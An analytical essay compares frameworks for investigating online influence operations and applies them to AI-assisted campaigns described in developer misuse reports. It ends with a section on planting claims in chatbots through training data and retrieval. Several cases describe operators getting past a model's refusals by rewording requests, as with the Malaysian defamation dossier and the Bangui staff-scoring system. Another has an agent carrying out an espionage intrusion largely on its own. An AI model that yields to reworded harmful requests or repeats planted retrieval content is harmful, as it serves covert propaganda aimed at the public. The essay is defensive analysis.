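The chain is meant to find the earliest point at which someone could have detected and disrupted an operation. Nimmo and Hutchins illustrate this with a hypothetical network that registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them generated faces and then floods a platform with links to state media. The links are the most obvious sign, but by the time they appear the operation is already running. An investigator who works backwards can look for the combination of email provider and generated face among new accounts, and perhaps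 remove them before they post. Nimmo and Hutchins call finding several such points "completing the kill chain". Somebody has to reconstruct one operation in full before its early phases can help to catch the next, so this method doesn't protect the first operation's audience.

The Online Operations Kill Chain covers fraud, espionage, harassment and influence operations. In an interview for The Record's *As major elections loom, Meta unveils its internal Online Operations Kill Chain*, Nimmo recalled colleagues from different teams comparing cases and asking, "Hang on, your bad guys do that too?" All these operations need to get online, and most need accounts that look genuine. Some fall into more than one category. Ghostwriter, for instance, combined hacking with influence, and a team using only an influence framework might have missed the hacking.

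AI-generated profile pictures are a good example of what a shared record can reveal. Graphika first documented their large-scale use in December 2019. By April 2022, all four networks in Meta's latest round of takedowns for coordinated inauthentic behaviour were using them, and Nimmo told The Record that similar pictures had begun to appear in scams and espionage. One team's detector for these pictures can therefore help several other teams.

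Pastor-Galindo and colleagues criticize existing frameworks, including the Online Operations Kill Chain, for describing online operations in general without a clear focus on social media campaigns. The Kill Chain also stops at engagement. A romance scam ends when the victim sends money, which an investigator can trace, but an influence operation is meant to change what people think, and none of the ten phases covers that.

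### Operators do not follow the order

PeaceData's operators approached a writer (phase eight) before moving the conversation to email (phase six), and they returned to phase three each time they looked for another writer. *Interrupting the Chain*, which does not claim that the phases happen in order, adds that an operator may exploit a target without any tailored reconnaissance.

Nimmo and Hutchins reply that the phases are modular and that few cases will include them all. Hutchins added in the interview that an investigator can begin at step three or step seven and work in both directions, as long as they reconstruct the adversary's timeline. On this view, the chain mainly helps investigators check whether they have finished. This answers the point about skipped phases well, but it doesn't address repetition.

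When operators keep coming back, the end of one operation can run into the start of another, which the Online Operations Kill Chain paper calls a "daisy-chain effect". The paper acknowledges that any dividing line is largely arbitrary, but suggests treating an operation as new if most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets have changed. Without some such rule, every restart would count as another operation. Under this one, a harassment network that returns on the same IP addresses with the same branding is still the old operation. People linked to the Internet Research Agency began a new operation when they set up in Ghana in 2020 with new premises, new accounts and a cover story as a local charity.

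Early detection requires a much less strict sequence than the diagram implies. An operator must have an account before posting from it, which alone makes the account worth looking for. The claim about breaking the chain requires a stricter sequence. Nimmo and Hutchins write in their summary that breaking one link can disrupt "at least part of the operation", but later write that disrupting one tactic can disrupt all of it. PeaceData fits the first, more cautious claim better. If Facebook had blocked the political advertisements, the operators would still have had a website, a staff of real writers and a way to pay them.

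### Working around the diamond

The kill chain gives investigators a sequence, but it doesn't show how to get from one piece of evidence to the next. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, a technical report for the US Department of Defense, start from a single event. In every event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. For example, a spy (adversary) sends a remote-access program (capability) from a rented server (infrastructure) to an engineering firm (victim). They write the event as a list of pairs:

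E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄), …⟩

Each c is the analyst's confidence in that entry, so an analyst can record high confidence in the server and low confidence in the spy. The remaining entries include the start and end times, the phase and the result. An empty entry marks a gap that the analyst should try to fill.

The Diamond Model can include a kill chain. Analysts arrange the events between one adversary and one victim by phase. Caltagirone and colleagues let analysts choose the phases because nobody has found a set that fits all malicious activity.

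Lines between the corners show where evidence about one normally leads to evidence about another. In the basic diamond no line runs directly from the adversary to the victim, so an investigator has to go by way of the tools or the infrastructure. Caltagirone and colleagues call this "pivoting" and give an example with five steps:

1. A company finds malware on its network.
2. Its analysts take the malware apart and find the web domain that controls it.
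3. They look up the IP address behind that domain.
4. The company's firewall logs show other machines contacting the same address.
5. The registration details of the address point to the adversary.

The last step often fails because adversaries register under false names. But a false name that appears in several registrations still links those cases. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* warns that the diamond shows analysts only what they might be able to discover.

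The Diamond Model also distinguishes the adversary's operator, who does the work, from the adversary's customer, who benefits from it. These may be the same person. In the port campaign, the operator is the contractor and the customer is the government, so an analyst who has identified only the contractor has filled in half of the model's adversary corner.

### A diamond with a story in the middle

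Recorded Future's *The Diamond Model for Influence Operations Analysis* adapts the model to propaganda. It renames the "victim" the "audience" and the "adversary" the "influencer", partly because a hired public relations firm may not know what it is promoting. The socio-political axis connects these two and covers what the influencer wants from the audience and why the audience might listen. Capabilities and infrastructure form the technical axis, and the narrative goes in the centre.

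Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that earlier frameworks cover only isolated parts of a campaign. Its addition to the diamond still fills a gap, because an analyst using this version would have had to rewrite the centre when the howitzer story changed from capture to sale.

One of the paper's two worked examples concerns Chinese officials who blamed the United States for Covid-19. A foreign ministry spokesperson posted the claim openly, so the influencer corner was known from the start. The other example is a better test because the infrastructure, audience and narrative were visible but the influencer was hidden. In June 2021 Graphika reported on a set of accounts on Gab and Parler, two lightly moderated social networks popular with the American far right. The accounts posed as patriots and claimed that Donald Trump had been cheated of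 the 2020 election.

Graphika's researchers started from the infrastructure. Many of the accounts had previously been used for NAEBC, a fake right-wing news outlet that Graphika and Reuters had exposed in October 2020 as a suspected Russian operation. The researchers then found that the accounts were active during daytime working hours in Russian time zones and went quiet over the New Year, when many Russians take a long holiday. The accounts' posts also contained English mistakes typical of Russian speakers. In May 2021 Facebook had attributed NAEBC to the Internet Research Agency, which made the agency the likely name for the diamond's empty adversary corner.

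Some of these clues are stronger than others. The reused accounts tie the activity to one earlier operation, unless someone had sold them or passed them on. The working hours and grammar narrow the range of possible operators but would fit many people. The name depends on Facebook's attribution of NAEBC, so the conclusion can be no firmer than that attribution.

A narrative helps an analyst explain what an operation is trying to do to its audience, but it is a poor guide to who runs it. In this case it did not help to identify anyone. Recorded Future suggests asking who gains from a story. In its example, a false claim of election fraud, the answer is the losing candidate and party. That reasoning would have led an analyst studying the Gab and Parler accounts away from Saint Petersburg. Many real Americans were telling the same story, which is presumably why the operators chose it. The operators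 had also run PeaceData for readers on the left, so an analyst who grouped operations by narrative would have separated the two.

Recorded Future's adapted diamond also omits a useful part of the original, the entry for each event's result. The paper instead discusses the campaign's limited reach under "capabilities", where few readers would look for it.

### What an operator can afford to lose

The operators on Gab and Parler had moved there after larger platforms removed their accounts, but their tactics still resembled those of earlier campaigns by the Internet Research Agency. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) offers an explanation. Bianco wrote it after the security company Mandiant published a long report on a Chinese hacking group and defenders rushed to use the list of web domains at the back, which he thought was the least valuable part.

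The pyramid ranks evidence by how much trouble an intruder has in replacing it. Hash values, which are digital fingerprints of files, are at the bottom. Changing a single bit of a file gives it a different fingerprint, so blocking one barely hinders the intruder. IP addresses are also easy to change, and domains are slightly harder because somebody has to register and pay for them. The traces that an intruder's software leaves on networks and machines rank above these, and the software itself ranks higher still because it takes time to replace and learn. Behaviour is at the top. If defenders can detect a method whatever tools the intruder uses, the intruder has to learn a new way of working. Bianco argued that if defenders can do this for many of an adversary's methods, the adversary must either give up or start from scratch.

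The lower levels of the Pyramid of Pain apply well to influence operations. After Meta blocked Doppelganger's first set of domains, the operation created more to redirect people to its cloned news sites, and Meta had blocked more than 250 of these by October 2022. Colley (2026), in *Counter-FIMI*, cites forensic research which found that many of the clones were basic and unfinished, possibly because their makers expected to lose them. Blocking domains does little to disrupt an operator who plans for such losses.

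The top level is less reliable. Using generated profile pictures is a behaviour, but operators could get the pictures from free websites, so they were about as easy to obtain as an IP address. Other changes took more effort or limited an operation's reach. Secondary Infektion's operators experimented with lasting personas between 2014 and 2016, then switched to single-use accounts. Losing any one account then mattered little, but an account with a single post has no time to gain followers. The people who set up in Ghana had to acquire a building and maintain a false charity.

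Methods seem to take more time or money to replace when they need other people's trust or labour. An operator can replace a picture in seconds, but needs months to build a following or a group of willing contributors. Which methods need other people also changes over time. PeaceData's operators hired writers and a translator in 2020, but a language model can now supply fluent text for far less money.

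Behaviour is also harder to act on in influence operations than in the network intrusions Bianco wrote about. A security team can look for a particular way of stealing passwords because ordinary staff have no reason to use it. Influence operators often post links, use hashtags or buy advertisements, and a platform that blocked those activities would block its own customers. Investigators can act on behaviour only when they find a combination unusual enough to distinguish the operators from everyone else, which is why Nimmo and Hutchins's example pairs a generated face with an obscure email provider.

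### Does disruption work?

Both the kill chain and the pyramid are based on the assumption that disrupting an operation does some good. Colley's review for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, published in July 2026, is the most recent attempt to find out whether it does. It covers English-language research since 2016 and separates tactical disruption, which limits the spread of material, from strategic disruption, which aims to deter the people responsible by imposing consequences on them.

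Tactical measures can have clear short-term effects. After the European ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its website from search engines fell by 100 percent, visits from social media fell by 70 percent, and its worldwide traffic fell by 18 percent. RT gradually found ways around the ban, including copies of its site at other addresses, but these took time and money.

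The evidence on takedowns of covert networks is less encouraging. Platforms removed more than 350 coordinated campaigns between 2018 and 2021, but Doppelganger and Spamouflage both continued at scale after major removals. Colley concludes that takedowns are more likely to produce "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". Takedowns also risk publicizing an operation. Neither Doppelganger nor Spamouflage had attracted much engagement, and Colley suggests that both got more attention from politicians and the press than they deserved.

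Sanctions and prosecutions have a similarly mixed record. Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, for its part in Doppelganger, but in 2026 EU DisinfoLab reported that the company could still use web hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland. According to a 2024 US indictment, RT had paid Tenet Media, an American company, $10 million through shell companies to produce videos and other content with hidden Russian government messaging. Tenet shut down and YouTube closed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers, but there is no evidence that this changed RT's plans.

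Colley finds no proof that any of these measures deters a state over the long term, and doubts that proof is possible, since an operation that never happens leaves nothing to study. The other evidence is limited too, because most of it concerns Russian campaigns against Western countries, and most studies test one measure at a time although governments use several together. Platforms hold the best data and are sharing less of it. When Facebook announced in 2018 that demoting posts rated false by fact-checkers cut engagement with them by 80 percent, outsiders had little way to check the figure. Colley's doubts about the evidence are more persuasive than a sceptic's would be, because Colley argues for more disruption, including measures aimed directly at the producers.

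The review does not compare operations caught early with those caught late, which would be the real test of the kill chain. The nearest evidence is that removing a post works best when done quickly, because most engagement comes within a few hours. This supports acting quickly after publication, but Nimmo and Hutchins hope to act before it. Their argument is sensible but largely untested. A platform that tried to prove it by counting removals would risk another mistake Colley warns about. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead and captured weapons and believed they were winning, while the South Vietnamese government was losing legitimacy.

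### Which framework for which question

The Atlantic Council's *SCOTCH* (2021) has a narrower use. It is a formula for briefing a decision-maker in one sentence that covers source, channel, objective, target, composition and hook. For PeaceData, the sentence would be roughly "The Internet Research Agency used a fake news site and Facebook groups to stir up political argument among left-wing readers, with articles by real freelancers and the appeal of a small independent outlet." This is quick to read, but it presents the objective, which is an inference, with as much certainty as the website.

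RICHDATA, from *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a campaign in stages, much like a marketing plan. The stages run from reconnaissance through infrastructure, content, deployment, amplification and trolling to "actualisation", when the targets change their minds or take action. Nimmo and Hutchins left out that last stage, and an analyst who wants to include it will need evidence about the audience as well as the operator.

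| Framework | Question an analyst can answer with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DISARM | Which known techniques did the operators use? | Order, procedures and the links between pieces of evidence |
| Online Operations Kill Chain | How early could somebody have caught this? | Strategic goals and effects on the audience |
| Diamond Model | Where can the evidence in hand lead next? | The content of the message |
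| Recorded Future's diamond | What story connects the operator to the audience? | A place for results |
| Pyramid of Pain | Which losses would cost the operator most? | Whether ordinary users behave the same way |
| SCOTCH | How can a decision-maker grasp the operation in a sentence? | How the campaign draws on stories already in circulation |
| RICHDATA | How is a campaign meant to get from studying people to changing their minds? | A way to tell whether it succeeded |

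## How well do the frameworks describe operations built with AI?

Social media platforms usually first see an influence operation once its posts are circulating. The developer of an AI model may see it earlier, when an operator asks the model for a list of targets or software to manage fake accounts. Developers' reports can therefore fill in some of the planning and preparation that DISARM analysts normally have to guess at. They also show a weakness in the frameworks, which let analysts record that an operator used AI but give them no good way to record what difference it made.

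### What an AI developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, among other misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators could see what the operators asked its AI model, Claude, to do, including requests for campaign manuals, target databases, employment contracts and systems for scoring staff. Platforms see almost none of this material because operators publish only the results.

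Anthropic cannot see what happens to material once it leaves Claude. It relies on public research, press reports and data from other companies to find out whether anyone published or read the material. In one case, it banned four accounts that prepared material for Russian state media, and matched some of their output to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output Claude had helped to write.

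Each developer also sees only how its own product is used. One operator in Bangladesh asked Claude for hundreds of image prompts, but Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic supposes that another company's model made the pictures. Other operators host models themselves, so no developer has logs of their work. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was probably writing articles with two self-hosted, uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3.

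Published cases therefore over-represent people who used a commercial service and got caught. Anthropic narrows the sample further by choosing its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. The cases show what operators have tried, but counting techniques across them would not show how common each one is. Developers also have a commercial reason to present their safeguards as effective, but Anthropic's account is more credible because it reports cases in which an operator reworded a refused request and carried on.

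### Two ways to write up a case

Anthropic gives each group a code and opens each case with a summary that usually names the suspected operator and rates the operation's reach. The sections that follow are "Key findings", "Attack lifecycle and AI usage", and "Disruption and mitigations", which covers how the company found the activity and what it did about it. Most cases end with domains, accounts or other indicators that other investigators can search for.

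Anthropic's lifecycle sections do not follow a fixed set of phases, although the heading suggests a kill chain. One lists four uses of Claude, and another consists of two sentences about batches of tweets. A reader who wants to compare two cases by phase has to sort their contents into phases first.

In earlier reports, OpenAI used the headings actor, behaviour, completions and impact. These follow François's ABC but replace content with "completions", the text a model produces. Its report on the International Burke Institute, the fake expert community run from Russia, used "Actor", "AI activity", "Non-AI activity" and "Impact" instead. The change suits the case because the institute's website was the centre of the operation and OpenAI's models had not written the articles on it.

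OpenAI's "non-AI" heading is slightly misleading, though, because it covers everything that OpenAI's own models didn't do. OpenAI found that a Slavic speaker seemed to have drafted some of the articles and put them through machine translation, which is a form of AI and has its own DISARM code. One article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that coalition, and an English or German writer would be unlikely to use the Russian word.

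### The LKM newsrooms, phase by phase

The largest fake-news network in Anthropic's report had about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents, with a focus on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC).

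Anthropic does not give a source for each finding, but for most of them the likely source is fairly clear from what was found. The table uses the phases of the Online Operations Kill Chain.

| Phase | What the operators did | Likely source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025; opened about 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Open sources, such as registration records and public profiles |
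| 2. Disguising assets | Invented journalists; gave many commenting accounts AI-generated photos | Open sources, with some inference about who is real |
| 3. Gathering information | Collected real news articles for Claude to rewrite | Developer's logs |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Gave Claude standard instructions on format, length and links; ran all the sites from one deployment | Logs for the instructions; technical traces for the deployment |
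| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Published thousands of articles designed to raise the sites' search rankings | Open sources for the articles; inference from the instructions for the purpose |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences; spread links through the commenting accounts | Logs for the slant; open sources for the links |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Nothing specific reported | None |

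An outside researcher could have found nearly everything in the first two rows. The logs matter most in the middle of the chain. A researcher who had only the published sites might suspect that a machine had rewritten someone else's article. Anthropic could see the instruction to do it, and that the operators sometimes added a political angle to a story that had none.

The kill chain is less useful for describing how the network produced its pages. In response to one request, Claude could adapt a source article for a national audience and return it as a formatted page with links to other pages on the site. That request spans at least three phases. Splitting it up would hide the fact that hardly anyone needed to handle the article between phases, which is what made the network cheap to run.

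Early signs of the network appeared in different places during the summer of 2025. A hosting company could have noticed dozens of news brands on shared infrastructure, X could have noticed hundreds of new accounts with generated faces, and Anthropic could have noticed one customer writing for all the brands. The sign of coordination that Anthropic reports came on September 11, when the sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably kept running for at least another eleven weeks.

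Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it could build an audience. Most of the articles did get little visible engagement. But the operation had already published 8,913 articles, which is late by the standard of the kill chain, a framework meant to help defenders act before publication. A developer may be able to see an operation early, but that only helps if someone recognises it as an influence operation.

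The Diamond Model better describes how the evidence led to LKM. The sites appeared independent, but a shared identifier tied them to a single deployment and a single Claude account. The model distinguishes an adversary's operator from its customer, and this evidence identifies only the operator. Anthropic infers that LKM was working for paying clients because the sites supported different political sides in different places, but it could not confirm any client's identity.

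It suspects that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda, and cites 318 articles that mostly supported the Congolese government's position. Those articles are only about 3.6 percent of the network's known output, so their number alone is weak evidence of a client. Stronger evidence is that in the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had links to the DRC, and its Congolese page was the most widely shared. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

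### Three other uses of AI

The Malaysian case involved fewer published articles but much more software. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election-manipulation platform. The company's documents called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and electoral records. They also built dashboards to run about a thousand fake X accounts, and one user requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

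Claude also rewrote real Malaysian journalism for the platform, to be published by a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, and the operators used it to prepare dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude identified one dossier as political defamation and declined to help, the operators negotiated milder wording and continued. Someone who saw only Malaysia Pulse would miss the targeting system, which was a more ambitious use of AI than rewriting articles.

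One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used automation to produce false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent requests to Claude in fixed batches, each producing 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 prompts, or about a hundred batches. The operator turned the output into audio and video, and a second program queued the videos for YouTube.

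The operator wanted material simple enough for "even village people" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of intent. But Anthropic could not tell from the logs who, if anyone, was behind the operator, and it found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work. It also could not identify the specific channels that carried the full output.

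The people behind the Burke Institute used AI for much less. They mainly asked ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting articles on the institute's site and replies to real users of the newsletter service Substack. Most of the replies invited those users to follow the institute. They told the model to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and another generated logos for a dozen channels.

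The institute's apparent authority came from other sources. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Nearly all the articles in OpenAI's sample were copied, which required no AI and gave the operators better scholarship than they could easily have generated. OpenAI still found the operation through the posts, though they were a minor use of AI within it.

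### What DISARM's AI labels record

All four operations used AI-generated text, which has its own DISARM code. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001* covers both text that someone generates with AI and "autonomous generation", in which a bot creates content without human input. The Burke Institute's promotional posts and the Bangladeshi program's hundred batches would therefore get the same code, although only the Bangladeshi program comes close to running by itself.

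DISARM also has codes for other kinds of AI output. DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.008* covers machine translation and would fit the article with the "Svetofor coalition". The faces on LKM's commenting accounts belong under DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0145.002*, on AI-generated account imagery. An analyst would use a separate code, DISARM Foundation's *Develop AI-Generated Images (Deepfakes)* (2024), for a generated picture that supports a story. DISARM has similar codes for video and audio. These distinctions are useful because a fake face and a fake photograph of a riot deceive people about different things.

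Analysts can use two further codes to record which kind of AI service an operator used. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0154.001* covers platforms that produce text, such as ChatGPT, and its *Technique T0154.002* covers those that produce images, video or audio. The second entry mentions that operators have got around the platforms' protections. An analyst could apply the text-platform code to the Malaysian case even if no generated text had reached the public, because the operators had accounts with Claude. But the same code would apply to someone who used a chatbot once to correct a caption.

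All of these codes describe AI either as a kind of content or as a service available to an operator. None covers a persistent agent (an AI system that keeps working through a series of tasks with its own tools and stored instructions), a memory file shared by several operators, or the use of AI to manage staff. Anthropic's report has examples of all three.

One involved people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group also known as the MEK. They shared an agent platform in which each workspace had its own long-term memory files. The files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. The operators also had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes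 the contacts did not know that AI was involved. The label "AI-generated text" would be correct for those conversations, but it would not distinguish them from an AI-written press release.

Shared memory also changes what investigators should look for. The users in this case did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but the same playbook appeared in every workspace. Anthropic observed more generally that people producing content for such systems need not know one another. An investigator who looked only for common IP addresses or a group chat could conclude that the users were unconnected. In the Diamond Model, the shared playbook would be a good place to pivot from one user to the next.

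The case of AI-run staff management comes from a radio station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also drafted a scoring system and a dismissal process, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire after the operator scored employees' articles. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scores. DISARM's codes for AI output do not fit this case because none of this was content for an audience.

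The Online Operations Kill Chain handles both cases better because an analyst can add a shared memory file or an automated staff review to its coordinating and planning phase as a new procedure. But the phase still does not distinguish a person who follows a plan from an agent that carries one out.

DISARM's maintainers may add something like this. According to the DISARM Foundation's *FAQs*, they planned to finish changing the live framework by the end of 2024 and then test a new version privately. Most of the AI codes therefore predate the operations described here. Adding an "AI agent" code would help analysts find similar cases, but it would have the same problem as "AI-generated text". An operator can use an agent for almost any technique in the catalogue, so the code would not show which techniques depended on the agent.

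### What 832 cyber cases showed about counting techniques

Computer security has more evidence on this problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to code. They summarised each user's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations.

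The users had applied AI to all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics. Writing malware was the most common use, at 560 accounts, while only 54 used AI for lateral movement (moving from one machine to another inside a network). AI is a way of carrying out most of the other techniques, so it doesn't belong in a single column of the matrix.

Guru and colleagues then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. They added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing. A person who had built working malware but had no known victim would then appear to pose no risk.

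The number of techniques was a poor guide to the risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI had given beginners a range that used to suggest experience.

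The clearest example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk users had more techniques. The software around the model set it apart. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, executed commands, stole credentials and chose each next step, and people intervened at only a few points. A reader could not tell from a list of the campaign's techniques that a machine had linked them together.

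Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no code for this kind of orchestration. It did have an entry for obtaining AI tools, and in March MITRE had added one for producing content. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) cites the espionage campaign as an example because Claude Code documented the attack as it proceeded. The entry is accurate, but it doesn't cover the part of the attack that worried investigators. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques in version 20, released that October.

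The study shows that technique counts do not track Anthropic's judgement of risk, but it does not establish whether they track harm. The risk score expresses how concerned Anthropic is about a case, and the company does not present it as a prediction of whether an attack will succeed. The score also includes the model's contribution, so it is unsurprising that a highly automated campaign scored highest. All 832 users had done enough to get banned and had left enough evidence for their activity to be coded. Leaving out milder cases narrows the range of the data and may have weakened the correlation.

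The warning against counting still applies to influence operations. AI did far less for the Burke Institute than for the Bangladeshi pipeline, but a DISARM coding of the institute would probably have more entries, because it had false experts, copied research, an index and a group of Telegram channels.

### How to record what AI added

Anthropic calls the difference AI makes to an operation "uplift", and judges it in cyber cases by speed, scale and depth. Influence analysts could use much the same criteria, and also ask whether AI supplied a skill the operators lacked and how much of the work ran without human involvement.

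| Operation | What the evidence suggests AI added | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| LKM newsrooms | Scale, with many languages and several political slants from one account | How much the agency could have published without AI |
| Malaysian platform | Technical labour, and possibly skill | Whether the company's own engineers could have built it anyway |
| Bangladeshi pipeline | Scale and some autonomy for one person | How much of the output anybody published |
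| Burke Institute | Fluent promotional posts and a partial disguise | Whether the operators needed AI for either |

The last column is hard to fill in because uplift is the difference between what an operation did and what it would have done without AI. LKM's 8,913 articles are a measure of output. To estimate uplift, an analyst would also need to know what the same agency produced before it used Claude, or what a similar agency produced without AI. Developers seldom have that information. They can see that a customer asked for a thousand articles, but not whether the customer would otherwise have hired writers, copied the articles or given up.

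Analysts can sometimes use logs to work out what AI contributed to an operation. In a Kenyan case, an operator gave Claude topics, talking points and hashtags and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. In some sessions the operator supplied drafted tweets. Anthropic concluded that people had already settled the political message and that Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity. The same operator used the same method to advertise retail brands. This finding is modest, but it is more informative than a framework code for AI-generated text.

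The simplest improvement would be to record the use of AI alongside the technique it served. DISARM already does something similar for personas, with a second code for whether the persona is authentic. An analyst could record "created inauthentic news articles" and add that a program wrote them in batches, that a person chose the topics, and that the evidence came from a developer's logs. Guru and colleagues recommend a comparable change to ATT&CK, with categories for autonomy and decision-making that apply across the existing techniques.

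Such a record should also include what the model refused to do. Anthropic reports that the operator in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. Analysts who coded only the published stories would record the anonymous claims but miss the more dangerous request. The Online Operations Kill Chain has phases for testing and evading a platform's defences, and analysts could reasonably apply them to an AI developer's defences as well.

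More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic makes this point about cyberattacks, noting that people directed every step of several of the most serious ones. The influence cases fit this pattern. The Bangladeshi program needed little supervision, but Anthropic found no sign that its stories spread beyond the accounts that posted them. The Russian state media workers stayed in charge throughout, using Claude as a kind of sub-editor, but their employers already had audiences.

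### When the evidence is a sales document

Sometimes investigators have a detailed description of an AI system but little proof that anyone used it. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals and sends them tailored messages through realistic personas. They also indicate that the company had gathered information on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy disputed this account.

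The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell. They are weaker evidence that the system worked as described, since companies exaggerate in proposals, and even weaker evidence that it persuaded anyone. An analyst who turned the product description into DISARM codes would produce a long and alarming matrix that did not distinguish promised features from observed ones. Nimmo and Hutchins's rule against recording undemonstrated behaviour would prevent this. The Diamond Model allows a compromise, in which an analyst enters the system as a capability, with a stated level of confidence, and leaves the audience and the result blank.

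Discarding the documents would also be a mistake, as another company's brochure shows. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The network's reporters had found the brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect member lists and then hack members' devices.

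In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the same company. The user was classifying social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, and had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. These activities closely matched the early stages in the brochure. Anthropic described the work as a pilot and found no evidence that the user had reached the later stages.

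A useful record would therefore give each capability its own status, such as claimed, built, deployed or seen by an audience. For S2T, Anthropic saw the classification system in operation, but the synthetic accounts were ready and apparently unused, and the hacking remained a claim. For the Malaysian platform, the operators built the targeting system and investigators found its fake accounts on X, but the millions of views on its dashboard are the operators' own figures. The operators also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, which gave them a reason to inflate those figures.

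## What changes when the audience is a chatbot?

Nimmo and Hutchins presented the Online Operations Kill Chain at a security conference in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nimmo told the audience they had designed it for operations with "a human at both ends of the chain", according to *Meta's new kill chain model tackles online threats*. One person wants to achieve an effect, and the other is the target.

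Some operators now write for the AI systems that people consult. People are still the final audience, but they read a chatbot's answer and may never see the operator's page. Operators also don't have to find these readers on social media, because the readers start the exchange by asking the chatbot a question.

### Two routes into an answer

Suppose the government that opposes its neighbour's container port wants chatbots to tell people that the port has ruined local fishing. It could try to get the claim into a model's training data, or into the web pages that a chatbot looks up when someone asks.

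Training is the slower route. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web and train a model to predict it, so a claim that appears on many pages can affect what the model writes. The government would publish its claim on hundreds of sites, hope that a developer collected the pages and did not filter them out, and wait for the next model. If this worked, the chatbot could state the claim without looking anything up.

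Retrieval can bring a new page into a chatbot's answers within hours. When someone asks whether the port has harmed fishing, the chatbot searches the web and writes an answer from a handful of pages. If newspapers and fisheries scientists have covered the question, the government's page competes with theirs. If nobody else has, the search may find only the government's page. Researchers call this kind of gap a data void, a term they first used for search engines.

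The evidence for retrieval is much better than the evidence for training, partly because chatbots often link to the pages they retrieved. Answers drawn from training carry no such links, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. The best hint of an effect through training comes from a study in *Nature*, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes. Models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. But those governments have shaped most of what their own media publish for years, and the study does not show that a covert campaign that plants a few thousand pages would work.

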